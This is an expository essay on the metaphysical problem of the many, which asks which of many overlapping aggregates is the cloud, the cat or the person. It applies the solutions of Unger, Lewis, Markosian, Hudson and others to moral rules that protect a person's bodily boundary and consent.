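# The problem of the many and the protection of persons: which overlapping candidate has the boundary?

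## What is the problem of the many, and why does it matter for protecting someone?

The problem of the many is a puzzle in metaphysics about how many things there are in a place where there seems to be exactly one. Peter Unger named the puzzle in a 1980 article, and Peter Geach published a closely related one the same year. Both start from the fact that clouds, cats and human bodies each consist of a huge number of small parts, and near their edges it is often unclear which parts belong to them. Many slightly different collections of parts are therefore equally good candidates for being the cloud, the cat or the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, it is not settled whether the solution should come from metaphysics, logic or the philosophy of language. The puzzle matters for ethics because many moral rules protect people by forbidding others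 to intrude on them, and such a rule seems to presuppose one person with one boundary.

### The cloud, the cat and the human body

Unger's own example is a cloud. It looks sharply bounded from the ground, but it is a swarm of water droplets that get sparser along almost any path outward from the centre, with no place where the cloud stops. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, a later essay that restates the case, Unger picks two droplets from this thin outer zone, one far to the left and one far to the right. One collection of droplets includes the left droplet but not the right, another includes the right but not the left, and they are otherwise the same. The two collections have the same number of droplets and may have the same mass and volume. If one of them is a cloud, it is hard to see why the other would not be. The outer zone is full of such pairs. Jones (2010), in *Too Many Cats*,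 a doctoral thesis on the puzzle, roughly estimates that with millions of droplets just inside the edge and millions just outside it, swapping one droplet for another already yields a million million clouds.

The blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006) reprints Geach's example of a cat called Tibbles, who is alone on a mat and has at least 1,000 hairs. The whole mass of feline tissue on the mat is one lump, and for each of 1,000 hairs there is another lump made up of everything except that hair, which gives 1,001 lumps. Any lump that lacks one hair would clearly be a cat if someone plucked that hair out. But plucking a hair cannot bring a cat into existence, so the lump must already have been a cat, and there are 1,001 cats on the mat. Geach thought this conclusion absurd, as does nearly everyone.

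Geach's argument has a gap because his hairs are firmly rooted. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, an essay first published in 1993, replies that plucking a hair creates no new cat because it merely turns the lump without that hair from a large part of Tibbles into the whole of Tibbles. Lewis then closes the gap by supposing that Tibbles is shedding. A hair that is coming out gradually loosens until only the hairs around it hold it in place, and at some stage it is neither definitely part of the cat nor definitely not. If all 1,000 hairs are at that stage, nobody can dismiss the lump without the seventeenth hair as a cat with a bit missing, because that hair may not be part of the cat. Lewis adds that 1,001 candidates is now far too low a count, since there are also lumps that omit several hairs, such as the one that lacks four particular hairs and keeps the rest.

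A human body is in the same position as the shedding cat. It loses matter in sweat, excretion and flakes of dead skin, and takes matter in with every breath and meal. These changes are gradual. A flake of skin hangs on by fewer and fewer cells, and a molecule of water takes time to pass from the gut into the blood. Gradual change matters here only because it leaves some parts halfway in or out of the body at any single moment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the puzzle is not about change itself. Lewis adds that if a person comes into existence gradually, and dies at least a little gradually, it is also unclear which first and last moments belong to that person's life.

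A droplet roughly just has to be close enough to a cloud to be part of it, but a speck of dust on Tibbles's skin is very close to Tibbles without being part of him. Jones suggests that a part of an animal has to be bonded to the rest of it, by attachment, causal interaction and perhaps more. These relations also come in degrees, so the edge of an animal is still gradual, but along more dimensions than the edge of a cloud.

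Builes and Hare give a human version of the problem in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*. They consider the object made up of all Barack Obama's cells except one skin cell. If that cell is healthy, one can reply, as with Geach's rooted hair, that the object is merely a large part of a man. That reply is much harder to defend if the cell is in a flake of skin about to drop off.

Squires (2024), in *A Hylomorphic Solution to the Problem of the Many*, argues that a better theory of matter would not remove the problem. If the ultimate parts of a cloud are point particles, the same argument applies to particles instead of droplets. If matter is continuous, with no smallest parts, we can imagine 1 percent of the cloud vanishing. The other 99 percent would still be a cloud, so Squires concludes that it was one already. That last step repeats Geach's argument about the plucked hair and is open to Lewis's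 reply. It would be safer to say that continuous matter can also thin out gradually, which is enough to raise the problem.

An *aggregate*, or fusion, is the object made up of a given collection of parts. A *borderline part*, such as a loose hair, is neither clearly in the thing nor clearly outside it. A *candidate* is any of the overlapping aggregates with as good a claim as any other to be the cloud, the cat or the person. The *core* is everything all the candidates share, and the *union* is everything that belongs to at least one of them.

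The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a cloud with a core, a, and just two borderline droplets, w1 and w2. There are four candidates: a alone, a with w1, a with w2, and a with both. Here the core and the union of the candidates are themselves candidates, the smallest and the largest, but they don't have to be. If a cloud had to contain exactly one of the two droplets, only a with w1 and a with w2 would qualify. Jones makes the general point that combining two candidates does not always yield a third.

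### Eight claims that cannot all be true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns the cloud case into a set of eight claims. Each looks true when taken alone. In plain words, and numbered from one, they are:

1. There are several different collections of droplets, and for each of them it is unclear whether its droplets form a cloud.
2. There is a cloud in the sky.
3. There is at most one cloud in the sky.
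4. The droplets in each collection make up an aggregate.
5. Different collections make up different aggregates.
6. If this is a cloud in the sky and that is a cloud in the sky, and this is not identical with that, then there are at least two clouds in the sky.
7. If any one of these collections makes up a cloud, then whatever any other of them makes up is a cloud too.
8. Every cloud consists of some collection of droplets.

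These claims contradict each other. There is a cloud, A (claim 2), made up of a collection of droplets (claim 8). Another collection also plausibly forms a cloud (claim 1), and its droplets make up an aggregate, B (claim 4). Since the two collections differ by at least one droplet, B is not A (claim 5). But A is a cloud, so B is a cloud too (claim 7), and B is plainly in the sky. There are therefore at least two clouds (claim 6), but claim 3 allows at most one.

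Resolving the problem requires giving up one of the claims or finding a fault in the reasoning. Claim 1 only describes the scene, so the choice is among the other seven. In 1980 Unger dropped claim 2 and concluded that there are no clouds, whereas Lewis held that there can be many clouds and still be one as people ordinarily count. The same argument applies to a person sitting in a chair, but each solution is then harder to accept, because it can mean saying that nobody is in the chair or that millions of people are.

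### How many candidates there are

Suppose a thing has m borderline parts, each of which may be in or out regardless of the others. Each borderline part doubles the number of candidates, so there are 2^m. These candidates differ in size, and perhaps only one size is right. So suppose that every candidate must contain exactly half of the borderline parts (with m even and the parts all equally large). The number of candidates is then the number of ways to choose m/2 parts from m, written "m choose m/2".

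| Borderline parts (m) | All candidates (2^m) | Candidates of one size (m choose m/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 |

With four loose hairs, requiring candidates to be of equal size cuts their number from sixteen to six. This requirement never brings the number close to one, and the number remaining grows with the number of loose hairs. For Lewis's 1,000 loose hairs, there are about 10^301 candidates, of which more than 10^299 are of equal size.

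These figures are upper limits, because some combinations will be worse candidates than others. For example, a hair held in place only by its neighbours is a poor part of any aggregate that omits them. This hardly matters for a human body, because an enormous number of combinations would remain even if nearly all were ruled out. Builes and Hare estimate that a kilogram of human flesh contains roughly 10^26 atoms. If only one atom in a billion billion were borderline, a 70-kilogram body would have about seven billion borderline atoms, and 2^m would have some two billion digits.

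### Why this is not the sorites paradox

The problem of the many is easily confused with an older puzzle, the sorites paradox or paradox of the heap, which depends on vague words and long chains of small steps. Jones illustrates the older puzzle with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was young ten seconds after his birth and, Jones supposes, no longer young forty years after it. Yet it seems that one more second can never make a young person no longer young. If so, adding enough seconds leads to the conclusion that Russell was still young at forty. The paradox arises because the principle about one more second can be applied repeatedly to its own result.

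Unger's argument relies on the principle that anything that differs only minutely from a *typical* cloud, in the respects that matter for being a cloud, is itself a cloud. The qualification about relevant respects is needed because a cloud together with one droplet from somebody's bathtub differs very little from the cloud alone, but is certainly not a cloud. The principle doesn't imply that the second thing is a typical cloud, so it can't be applied repeatedly to show that empty sky is a cloud. Openshaw makes the same point about cats in *Thinking about Many*. Applying the principle just once to each of the millions of things that differ minutely from one typical cat produces all the cats the puzzle needs.

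The swapped droplets show more clearly how the problem of the many differs from the sorites. Suppose a decree ended the sorites for clouds by fixing the exact number of droplets a cloud must have. With ten borderline droplets and room for five of them, 252 candidates would meet the decree perfectly. These candidates are tied, so they don't form a series from better to worse with a hidden cut-off somewhere along it.

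As Openshaw observes, whether a lump of matter makes up a cat seems to depend on its large-scale features, and the candidates share those. Perhaps one of two opposing droplets in a real cloud is always slightly closer in than the other, but a difference in one particle's position seems like the wrong kind of thing to decide between the candidates.

Philosophers disagree about how far the problem involves vagueness. Lewis's version depends on borderline parts. Unger maintains that his own does not, and Openshaw agrees that the puzzle would remain even if it were clear exactly which things are parts of Tibbles, because many nearly identical lumps would still be equally good candidates. Jones argues that we need a theory of vagueness before we can say whether these are two puzzles or one.

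### A rule that needs a boundary

A *boundary constraint* is a rule that forbids certain intrusions into a protected being without its consent, even for a good end. Under such a rule, a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling patient, even to save somebody's life. Someone who weighs harms against benefits can count a tiny intrusion as a tiny harm. A boundary constraint instead divides acts into those that cross the boundary and those that do not, so it can apply only if there is a boundary.

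If a person's only borderline parts are two flakes of skin that are about to come off, there are four candidates, as with the two droplets. A knife in the chest enters the core, so it crosses the boundary of all four, and the problem of the many doesn't affect the verdict. But if a stranger peels off the first flake without asking, the two candidates that include it lose a part, while the other two lose only something that was touching them. The stranger may take both flakes if the protected boundary is that of the core, but neither if it is that of the union.

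A rule against crossing this person's boundary leaves open which of the four candidates' boundaries it protects. Nobody will go to court over a flake of skin, and a sensible rule would probably exempt trifles, but exempting small crossings doesn't settle whether the stranger crossed a boundary at all. The reference to consent has the same problem, because "its" consent is what counts and there are four candidates for "it".

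## Does anything in the world single out one candidate?

If some fact made one of the four candidates the person and the other three merely things that overlap the person, a boundary constraint would protect one boundary and require one consent. Unger argued that such a fact would require a *selection principle*, a property that exactly one candidate has and that explains why it, rather than any rival, is the cloud or the person. Jones shows how hard it is to find one. "Being the candidate that is a cloud" is trivial. An exact description of one candidate's particles would pick it out, but it couldn't be what makes the candidate a cloud, because other clouds have quite different particles. Also, if the selected candidate's one extra droplet had never existed, one of the others would have been the cloud instead. Lewis thinks nature is too gradual to contain a "handy joint" that separates one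 candidate from the rest.

Several philosophers have looked all the same for a fact, rather than a convention of speech, that leaves one person.

### A large part of a person is not a person

Common sense already includes one rule for discarding candidates. Sider (2001), in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, considers a house and House-minus, a slightly smaller object made of everything in the house except one window. Someone who owns the house owns one house, not thousands, so House-minus is not a house. It is disqualified because it is a large part of a house. A property is *maximal* if a thing lacks it whenever that thing is a large part of something else that has it. Sider argues that being a person, a cat or a rock is maximal too, and Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, extends the claim to consciousness.

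If the builders had never put the window in, House-minus would have been a house, even though it would have been no different in itself. Whether something is a house therefore depends on what exists outside it, which means that being a house is not an *intrinsic property*. If being a person is maximal, it is not intrinsic either. That is uncomfortable because, as Williams (2011) observes in *Part-Intrinsicality*, whether something is a person at a given time seems to depend on what that thing is like and not on its surroundings.

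Maximality has apparent exceptions. Two small tables pushed together can make a larger table without ceasing to be tables. Jones replies that someone counting the tables could sensibly answer "one" or "two" but hardly "three", and that such cases nearly always involve artefacts. So maximality probably holds for people.

In the example of the person with two flakes of skin about to come off, three of the four candidates are large parts of the one with both flakes, so if that one is a person, the others are not. But if a person's body can include at most one of the flakes, the candidate with both is ruled out and three remain. Maximality can still rule out the core alone, which is a large part of each of the other two. Neither the core with the first flake nor the core with the second is part of the other, so maximality gives no reason to prefer either.

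Suppose there are ten borderline parts, all equally large, and a candidate may include at most five. That allows 638 candidates. Maximality removes the 386 that include fewer than five, because each lies inside a larger candidate. The 252 that include exactly five all remain, because they are the same size and so none lies inside another.

The union of the candidates need not itself be a candidate, as the case with room for one flake shows, so there may be no single largest candidate. Jones adds that even where the union is a candidate, another aggregate leaves out one particle at the union's edge and includes one just beyond it. This aggregate and the union resemble each other as closely as the original candidates did, and neither contains the other. Treating the person as the union may therefore only raise the same puzzle again at the union's edge.

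A stricter rule would be that no two persons overlap massively. This guarantees at most one person even where the candidates are tied. But it counts against every tied candidate equally, and Jones points out that without some further reason to prefer one of them, the rule leaves no person. Maximality therefore gives someone who has to protect the person a reason to guard both flakes if both can belong to one body, but doesn't help them choose which to guard if only one can.

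### Brute facts

Markosian (1998), in *Brutal Composition*, denies that there has to be a selection principle. The argument starts from a question Peter van Inwagen made prominent, which is when several things make up one further thing. "Never" implies that there are no bicycles or people, and "always" implies that there is an object made up of London Bridge, a particle far below the surface of the moon and the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. Markosian rejects both answers as contrary to common sense. Markosian also rejects moderate answers, such as "when the things are fastened together", because each is unintelligible, has counterexamples or implies that the world itself is vague. Markosian concludes that the question has no true, informative and finitely long answer. On this view, whenever some particles make up a thing, that is a *brute fact*, which means it does not hold in virtue of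 any other fact.

This gives a quick solution to the problem of the many. Of all the nearly identical collections of particles where a person is sitting, only one makes up anything. The other aggregates do not exist, so there are no rival candidates to rule out. Markosian holds that there is no reason why that collection makes up something and the others do not.

Terence Horgan had already objected to a view of this sort. He grants that explanation must stop somewhere, but does not find it credible that it stops at a great mass of specific, unconnected facts about which particles make up something. If one bunch of particles makes up an object and another does not, he argues, there must be a reason. Markosian replies that some concepts have to be brute, because otherwise explanation would go on forever or run in a circle. Composition is a plausible case, because people grasp the concept easily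 and agree on many clear instances, yet despite long efforts no one has found what it depends on.

That reply has some force, but to solve the problem of the many, brute facts would have to distinguish collections that differ by one particle, which is where they are hardest to believe. Sider made a related point with a series of cases that runs in tiny steps from particles that make up an object to particles that do not. Somewhere in the series, composition must stop abruptly between two nearly identical cases. Markosian compares this to a series of people that begins with a left-hander five feet tall and ends with a right-hander seven feet tall. An abrupt change of handedness in that series is not troubling, because height doesn't determine handedness. The comparison is imperfect, because something else about a person presumably determines handedness, whereas brute composition depends on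 nothing further.

Jones objects instead that an appeal to brute facts doesn't answer Unger's challenge, which was to say why we should still believe there is only one cloud once we have noticed how alike the candidates are. Even if one candidate could be the only cloud for no reason, that gives us no reason to believe that there is one cloud rather than many. A guardian who sided with Markosian would also believe in one exact boundary but have no way of finding it, because no rule that anybody could state connects the boundary with anything else about the particles.

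### One body, one form

Unlike Markosian, Squires gives an explanation. Squires adopts Thomas Aquinas's theory that a living thing consists of matter and a *substantial form*, which makes the matter a living thing of a particular kind. In a human being, this form is the rational soul. Each living thing has exactly one substantial form, which belongs primarily to the whole body and to the parts only through the whole.

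Squires imagines a rabbit called Jack and compares the collection of bits that makes up Jack's body with three others: one with an extra bit, one with a bit missing, and one with a bit of Jack swapped for a bit from outside. The rule that no rabbit is part of another rabbit doesn't exclude the swapped collection, which neither contains Jack's body nor lies inside it. Squires argues that none of the three is a second rabbit, because a second rabbit would need a second form. It would also share Jack's heart, which would then have its existence through two forms at once. Squires holds that this is impossible, because nothing can give existence to what already has it.

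Hud Hudson had already rejected this kind of solution. He argued that someone who believes in forms or souls must either choose arbitrarily which of the many bodies has the form or give it to all of them, which yields many rabbits or one rabbit with many bodies. Squires replies that a collection of bits is a rabbit's body only by having the form in its own right, so there are no rabbit bodies that still need a form. Squires appeals to causes to explain why the form belongs to these bits and not to a slightly different collection. Jack's digestion takes in some matter and not other matter, and a cut removes some bits and leaves others.

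Digestion and the loosening of a flake of skin are gradual, but the solution needs an exact moment at which each bit enters or leaves the body. Aquinas's theory allows for this, because in it matter acquires a new form in an instant, however slow the preparation. Someone who doesn't already hold the theory has little reason to believe in such instants. Squires also concedes that we may be unable to identify the bits of Jack's body except as "whichever bits have his form". So a guardian who accepts substantial forms can be sure that there is one boundary, and that it has a causal explanation, without knowing whether a loose flake is inside it.

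### The person and the matter

E. J. Lowe and Mark Johnston each argued that the person is not any of the candidates, so the question "Which candidate is the person?" has a false presupposition. They rely on the distinction between constituting a thing and being identical with it, which philosophers often illustrate with a statue and its lump of clay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution*, some philosophers hold that the lump is the statue, because two material objects cannot be in the same place at the same time. Others hold that the lump *constitutes* the statue without being identical with it, because the two differ in important respects. A cloud and its droplets seem to differ in this way. If half the droplets fell and became puddles, there would still be a cloud, only smaller, but the aggregate of all the original droplets would be gone. On the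 second view, the 1,001 candidates in the case of Tibbles are lumps of matter that might constitute a cat, and the only cat is Tibbles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Lowe's answers to three objections from Lewis. One objection is that the distinction is unnecessary. If a cat is extended in time and has a part for each minute of its life, then one minute of the cat can be identical with one minute of some matter, even though the cat's whole life is not identical with the matter's whole history. Lowe answers that we need the distinction anyway to explain how a cat can outlast its matter. This will satisfy only people who reject Lewis's idea that things have parts in time.

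Lewis also complained that 1,001 cat-constituters are no improvement on 1,001 cats, since we would expect to find only one cat-constituter on the mat. Lowe can easily reply that "cat-constituter" is a philosopher's term, and that nobody has an everyday belief about how many cat-constituters there are.

The remaining objection is more troublesome. The constituters have the size, shape, weight and movements of a cat, and they purr. Lewis concluded that they are too much like cats not to be cats, which makes 1,002 cats including Tibbles. Lowe replies that this assumes that being a cat is an intrinsic property, when it may depend on a thing's history, its possible future or what it is part of. Sider's House-minus supports Lowe, because it is intrinsically just like a house but is not one.

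Even if Lowe's answers succeed, Jones finds a gap in the theory. The candidates are alike in every respect relevant to constituting a cat, so if one of them constitutes a cat, it is unclear why each of the others doesn't constitute another. Distinguishing a cat from its matter doesn't rule this out. Lowe and Johnston say it is vague which candidate constitutes Tibbles, but they assume there is only one cat to constitute. Someone charged with protecting a person would learn from them that the person is none of the four aggregates, but not whether a loose flake is part of the matter that constitutes the person.

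### Many constituters, one cat

Jones's own solution is to accept that every candidate constitutes a cat, but hold that they all constitute the same cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares "constitute" with "surround the building". A ring of police officers and a wider ring of reporters can surround the same building at once, even though the officers are not the reporters. Jones argues that slightly different lots of particles can likewise constitute the same cat at the same time.

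The argument for this starts from survival. Suppose that at noon only one candidate is on the mat, and it constitutes Tibbles. A minute later there are two, because a hair has come loose. A loose hair does not kill a cat, so Tibbles has survived the change, and at least one of the two candidates now constitutes him. For the other candidate to constitute him too, he would have to survive almost exactly the same change. Cats survive ordinary changes such as losing hair, purring and pouncing, and nothing about these changes favours one candidate over another that differs from it by one hair. So if Tibbles survives one of the two changes, he survives both, and both candidates constitute him. Jones's underlying idea is that the changes a thing can survive explain what constitutes it, rather than the other way round.

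One objection is that the two candidates fill slightly different regions, and a cat cannot fill two different regions at once. Jones replies that a cat has features such as its location only relative to the matter that constitutes it. Tibbles can therefore fill one region relative to one candidate and a slightly different region relative to the other without contradiction. On this view, a question like "Does Tibbles extend as far as the tip of this loose hair?" has no plain answer until somebody specifies a candidate.

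Jones's reply supports the consent part of the rule better than the others do, because it gives a reason to think that only one person's consent matters. A stranger who wants the two flakes would have one person to ask, but whether taking them without asking crosses that person's boundary would depend on which of the four collections of matter the rule applies to.

### Parthood by degrees

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that a particle is either part of a thing or not. Van Inwagen gives up this assumption. In Markosian's summary of the view, a particle deep inside van Inwagen's brain is part of him to degree 1, while one that he has just breathed in might be part of him to degree 0.1. The particles that make him up form a "fuzzy set", to which particles belong in varying degrees, rather than an exact set. So there is one man, and what belongs to him is a matter of degree at the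 edge.

Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Bertrand Russell think it is confused to call an object itself vague, because they hold that only language and other representations can be vague. Lewis also had trouble with the idea. He could imagine a cat with a vague extent only by superimposing three pictures: many precise objects, one object with an exact but secret outline, and an object that fades at its edges like a patch of light. He thought none of these was right, because each replaces the vagueness with some kind of precision.

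Hudson's objection is more damaging because he grants degrees of parthood and asks how they help. If particles are simply in or out, m borderline ones already yield 2^m candidates. If each can belong to any degree between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible candidates, one for every way of assigning degrees to the particles. Even if degrees came only in tenths, from 0 to 1, two flakes would yield 121 candidates instead of four. Suppose that the first flake is part of the person to degree 0.7. Van Inwagen denies that there is also a thing just like the person except that the flake is part of it to degree 0.6. As the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks, this resembles Markosian's claim that only one collection happens to make up anything, so the degrees do not seem to be what reduces the candidates to one.

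If parthood comes in degrees, someone who weighs harms could count the theft of a flake that is part of a person to degree 0.1 as a tenth of an intrusion. But under a boundary constraint, an act either crosses the boundary or doesn't, so anyone applying the constraint would still have to decide what degree of parthood is enough.

### Parthood at a region

Hudson proposed a different change to the idea of parthood. Suppose Tibbles loses his tail at noon on Monday. The tail is part of him that morning but not that afternoon, which suggests that parthood relates two things and a time. Hudson suggests that it instead relates two things and a *region* of space and time.

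The Stanford Encyclopedia works this out for its cloud with a core, a, and two borderline droplets, w1 and w2. On Hudson's view the smallest of the four usual candidates (the core alone) and the largest (the core with both droplets) still exist, but a single object, c, replaces the two in between. It exactly fills the region of the core and the first droplet, and it also exactly fills the region of the core and the second. What is part of c depends on the region:

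| Region | Is w1 part of c there? | Is w2 part of c there? |
|---|---|---|
| Core and first droplet | Yes | No |
| Core and second droplet | No | Yes |
| Core and both droplets | No | No |

The last row is the strangest, because c has no parts at all at the region that includes both droplets.

In Hudson's theory there are now three candidates instead of four, and they form a single nested series. The core is part of c, and c is part of the largest candidate, so there is no longer a tie between two middle candidates that maximality cannot break. If being a cloud is maximal, the largest candidate is the cloud and the other two are not.

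The Encyclopedia raises two doubts. The first is that if Hudson may rely on the principle that no cloud is part of another, he could instead rely on the principle that no two clouds overlap massively, and leave parthood unchanged. Hudson could reply that the principle about overlap does not settle which candidate is the cloud, whereas the nested series does. The second doubt is harder to meet. Hudson needs a reason to deny that there is also an object that has the first droplet as a part at its own region and has no parts at the other region. That object would be the old candidate with the first droplet, and a similar object would be the old candidate with the second. If such objects exist alongside c, there are five candidates instead of four. Hudson calls the theory "the least unappealing of a great host of unappealing alternatives" (quoted in Squires).

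If it is right, and if the candidate with both flakes is eligible to be the person, then that candidate is the person and both flakes deserve protection, so the guardian's task is at least clear.

### If nothing selects one, are there none?

Unger concluded in 1980 that nothing can single out one candidate. Either all of the candidates are clouds, then, or none is, and Unger decided that none is, because the concept of a cloud has presuppositions that cannot all be true. The argument applies to nearly every ordinary kind of thing, including human beings. This position is called *nihilism* about such kinds.

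Few philosophers accept nihilism. Hardly anything is harder to believe than that there are no people, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is probably enough to reject nihilism unless every alternative is equally bad. Nihilism also has awkward consequences for thought and speech, because we normally pick something out as "that cloud" or "that woman", and if nothing is a cloud or a woman, we may never succeed in doing so. Unger accepted these consequences as discoveries. Bradley Rettler adds that nihilism is less useful than it seems, because for each puzzle it solves there is a parallel puzzle that its rivals can solve and it can't. For example, denying that there are clouds or people does not resolve a sorites paradox about particles that have no parts.

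Nihilism also does not follow merely because a concept has inconsistent presuppositions. Matti Eklund and Roy Sorensen agree with Unger that vague concepts are in some sense incoherent, but they conclude that some claims are false even though anyone with the concept finds them compelling, not that nothing falls under the concept. So there may be people, even though one of our firm beliefs about what it takes to be a person is mistaken.

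According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects*, many philosophers who deny that there are tables or clouds make an exception for persons and other organisms. Van Inwagen does so because he holds that things make up a larger thing only when their activities constitute a life. This exception leaves persons for a boundary constraint to protect, but it also brings back the problem of the many, because a person who is shedding skin has just as many candidates as a cloud.

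Without the exception, there are no people for the constraint to protect, so a knife in the chest crosses nobody's boundary and there is nobody to refuse consent. A nihilist could still condemn the stabbing by rewording the rule to protect particles arranged the way we associate with a person. However, Jones observes that the puzzle doesn't depend on whether particles make up larger objects. When two flakes are coming loose, four overlapping collections of particles are arranged that way, and the reworded rule would have to apply to one or more of them.

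## Can there be many candidates and still one person, as Lewis argued?

Lewis agreed with Unger that nothing in nature singles out one candidate, but he still thought it true to say that there is one cat on the mat. His 1993 essay defends this in two ways. The first holds that just one candidate is a cat, although nobody has ever settled which. The second accepts that all the candidates are cats but denies that they are many, at least as people ordinarily count.

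### Nobody decided which candidate is the cat

Lewis suggests that one candidate is a cat and that each of the others is very like a cat but is not one, because it leaves a bit out, adds a bit, or does both.

It seems arbitrary which candidate counts as the cat, and Lewis agrees that it is. He thinks vagueness is *semantic indecision*. People use "cat" for one or another of the precise lumps on the mat, but they have never decided which, and trying to would have been a waste of effort. No secret fact could settle the matter either, because nobody ever decided how the answer should depend on such facts.

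But it often makes no difference that we haven't decided exactly what a word covers. Suppose someone says that a famous architect designed Fred's house, without having thought about whether "house" covers the attached garage. If the architect designed the garage too, the statement is true either way. A *precisification* is one admissible way of making vague words exact. Under *supervaluation*, a method Lewis takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others.

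In the case of the person with two loose flakes of skin, each precisification makes one of the four candidates the person:

| Sentence | Core alone | Core and first flake | Core and second flake | Core and both flakes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is exactly one person here | True | True | True | True | True |
| The person includes the heart | True | True | True | True | True |
| The person includes the first flake | False | True | False | True | Neither |
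| The core alone is a person | True | False | False | False | Neither |

For this to work, the choices of candidate for "cat" and "Tibbles" have to be linked. Suppose there are four candidates on Tibbles's mat, and each word could be made exact independently of the other. There would be sixteen combinations, and in twelve of them "Tibbles" would name something other than the cat. "Tibbles is a cat" would then be neither true nor false, which is absurd. So Lewis has every precisification pick the same candidate for both words, which leaves only the four combinations that make the sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such restrictions *penumbral connections*. A more familiar one is that if a borderline pile of sand counts as a heap, a slightly larger pile with much the same arrangement must too.

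Under this method, it is true that something on the mat is a cat, but it isn't true of any particular thing on the mat that it is a cat. Lewis admits that this is peculiar but thinks we can get used to it once we know the reason. He compares it to an old puzzle in which I owe you a horse, but there is no particular horse that I owe you. Any suitable horse would pay that debt, but it doesn't follow that guarding any suitable candidate would satisfy a duty to protect the person.

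Another objection, which Lewis traces to remarks by Saul Kripke, is that supervaluation works too well. The puzzle starts from the claim that all the candidates have an equal claim to be the cat. But on each precisification, one candidate is the cat and the others are not, so "the candidates have equal claims" comes out false and nobody can even state the problem. Lewis replies that the supervaluation rule is only a presumption, which lapses whenever it would make nonsense of what someone is trying to say. We may then say that the claims are equal, and even that all the candidates are cats. He doesn't think this concedes the puzzle. He would find it intolerable to have no good and natural sense in which there is only one cat, but his other solution supplies one that holds even when we call all the candidates cats.

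### Many cats that are almost one

Geach had already proposed a solution that accepts all 1,001 candidates as cats. He held that the lumps on the mat are different lumps of feline tissue but the same cat, so anyone who counts cats rather than lumps will count one. This requires a doctrine of *relative identity*, on which things are never simply identical, but only the same cat, the same lump or the same something else.

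According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think one objection is fatal to Geach's view. If two lumps are the same cat, they should have the same properties, yet one may include a hair that the other lacks. Geach's defenders have to deny that being the same cat implies having the same properties.

Lewis objects on other grounds. He agrees that people sometimes count by a relation looser than identity. For example, an infirm man may ask how many roads he has to cross. If the Chester A. Arthur Parkway and Route 137 have merged for a short stretch on his way, he can cross both there by crossing only one road. But Lewis doubts that the noun makes the difference Geach needs. The noun does matter when someone holds up Monday's and Tuesday's editions of a newspaper and asks "Same or different?", because there is no clear answer until they add "newspaper" or "issue".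 In the case of the cats, however, Lewis is just as hesitant about "same cat" and "same lump" as about plain "same".

Lewis also thinks that wherever it is natural to count by a relation looser than identity, the things we count as one share something that is strictly identical. The merged roads share the very same stretch, and two copies of Monday's paper are copies of the same issue. Geach never connects "same cat" with identity in this way, and he wouldn't want to, since he denies that there is any absolute identity.

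Lewis says that the real opposite of identity is having no part in common, and that there is a scale between the two. Conjoined twins who share only a finger are very close to having no part in common. Two candidates for Tibbles that differ by a few hairs are very close to identity, so they are *almost identical*. The idea comes from David Armstrong. Hawley, in *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent*, quotes his example of two terraced houses that are partly identical because they share a wall.

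Logicians usually take "There is one cat on the mat" to mean that some cat on the mat is identical to every cat on the mat. If all the candidates are cats, the sentence is false on that reading. Lewis weakens "identical" to "almost identical", which makes it true, so the cats are "many, but almost one". He calls it a blameless approximation to say simply that there is one cat, and thinks this is true enough in most contexts.

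The same goes for a person in a chair. Strictly, there are many persons, but someone who counts by almost-identity will say "one". This leaves open whether a moral rule should also count them as one.

### Why Lewis kept both solutions

Lewis accepted both supervaluation and almost-identity as solutions. He thought that some precisifications of "cat" apply the word to exactly one candidate, others apply it to every good candidate, and the context favours one kind or the other. Everyday contexts favour the one-cat kind, so we can say, by supervaluation, that there is one cat. When we compare the candidates and notice how equally cat-like they are, the context shifts to favour the many-cat kind. There is then still one cat in the sense that the candidates are almost identical.

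Almost-identity may also help to explain when supervaluation is appropriate. If someone says "I'm going to the bank" and their bank happens to stand beside a river, the statement is true in both senses of "bank". It would be strange to defend the statement on those grounds, because the senses are so different that the speaker presumably meant one of them. Supervaluation feels natural when the precisifications are close enough, as they are when they differ only in which of several almost identical cats they pick.

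Lewis had two reasons for not relying on almost-identity alone. One is the case of Fred's house. Fred owns one house, but the house with the garage and the house without it have an equal claim to be it. Unlike candidates that differ only by a loose hair, these two are too different to be almost identical, even though they share most of their parts. Almost-identity therefore cannot reduce them to one. Supervaluation can, because Fred has exactly one house on each precisification.

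The other reason has to do with sentences that are not about number. Suppose hair 17 is loose, and someone says "The cat on the mat includes hair 17". Lewis thinks this should be neither true nor false. To get that result without supervaluation, we would have to explain "the cat" when there are many cats. On Bertrand Russell's analysis of such phrases, the sentence has two equivalent translations:

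1. Something is identical to all and only the cats on the mat, and it includes hair 17.
2. Something is identical to all and only the cats on the mat, and every cat on the mat includes hair 17.

If all the candidates are cats, both translations are false, because nothing is strictly identical to all of them. If we replace "identical" with "almost identical", the first becomes true, because any candidate with the hair satisfies it, but the second stays false, because some candidates lack the hair. Saying that we are undecided between the relaxed translations brings supervaluation back. It is simpler to say that "the cat" refers to a candidate with the hair on some precisifications and to one without it on others.

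A loose flake of skin is in the same position as hair 17. If a stranger peels it off, "The stranger took a part of this person" is true on two of the four precisifications and false on the other two. On Lewis's combined theory, a boundary constraint has one person to protect, but it is neither true nor false that the stranger crossed that person's boundary. The theory is therefore not enough for a rule that must either permit or forbid the act.

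### Trouble for the undecided cat

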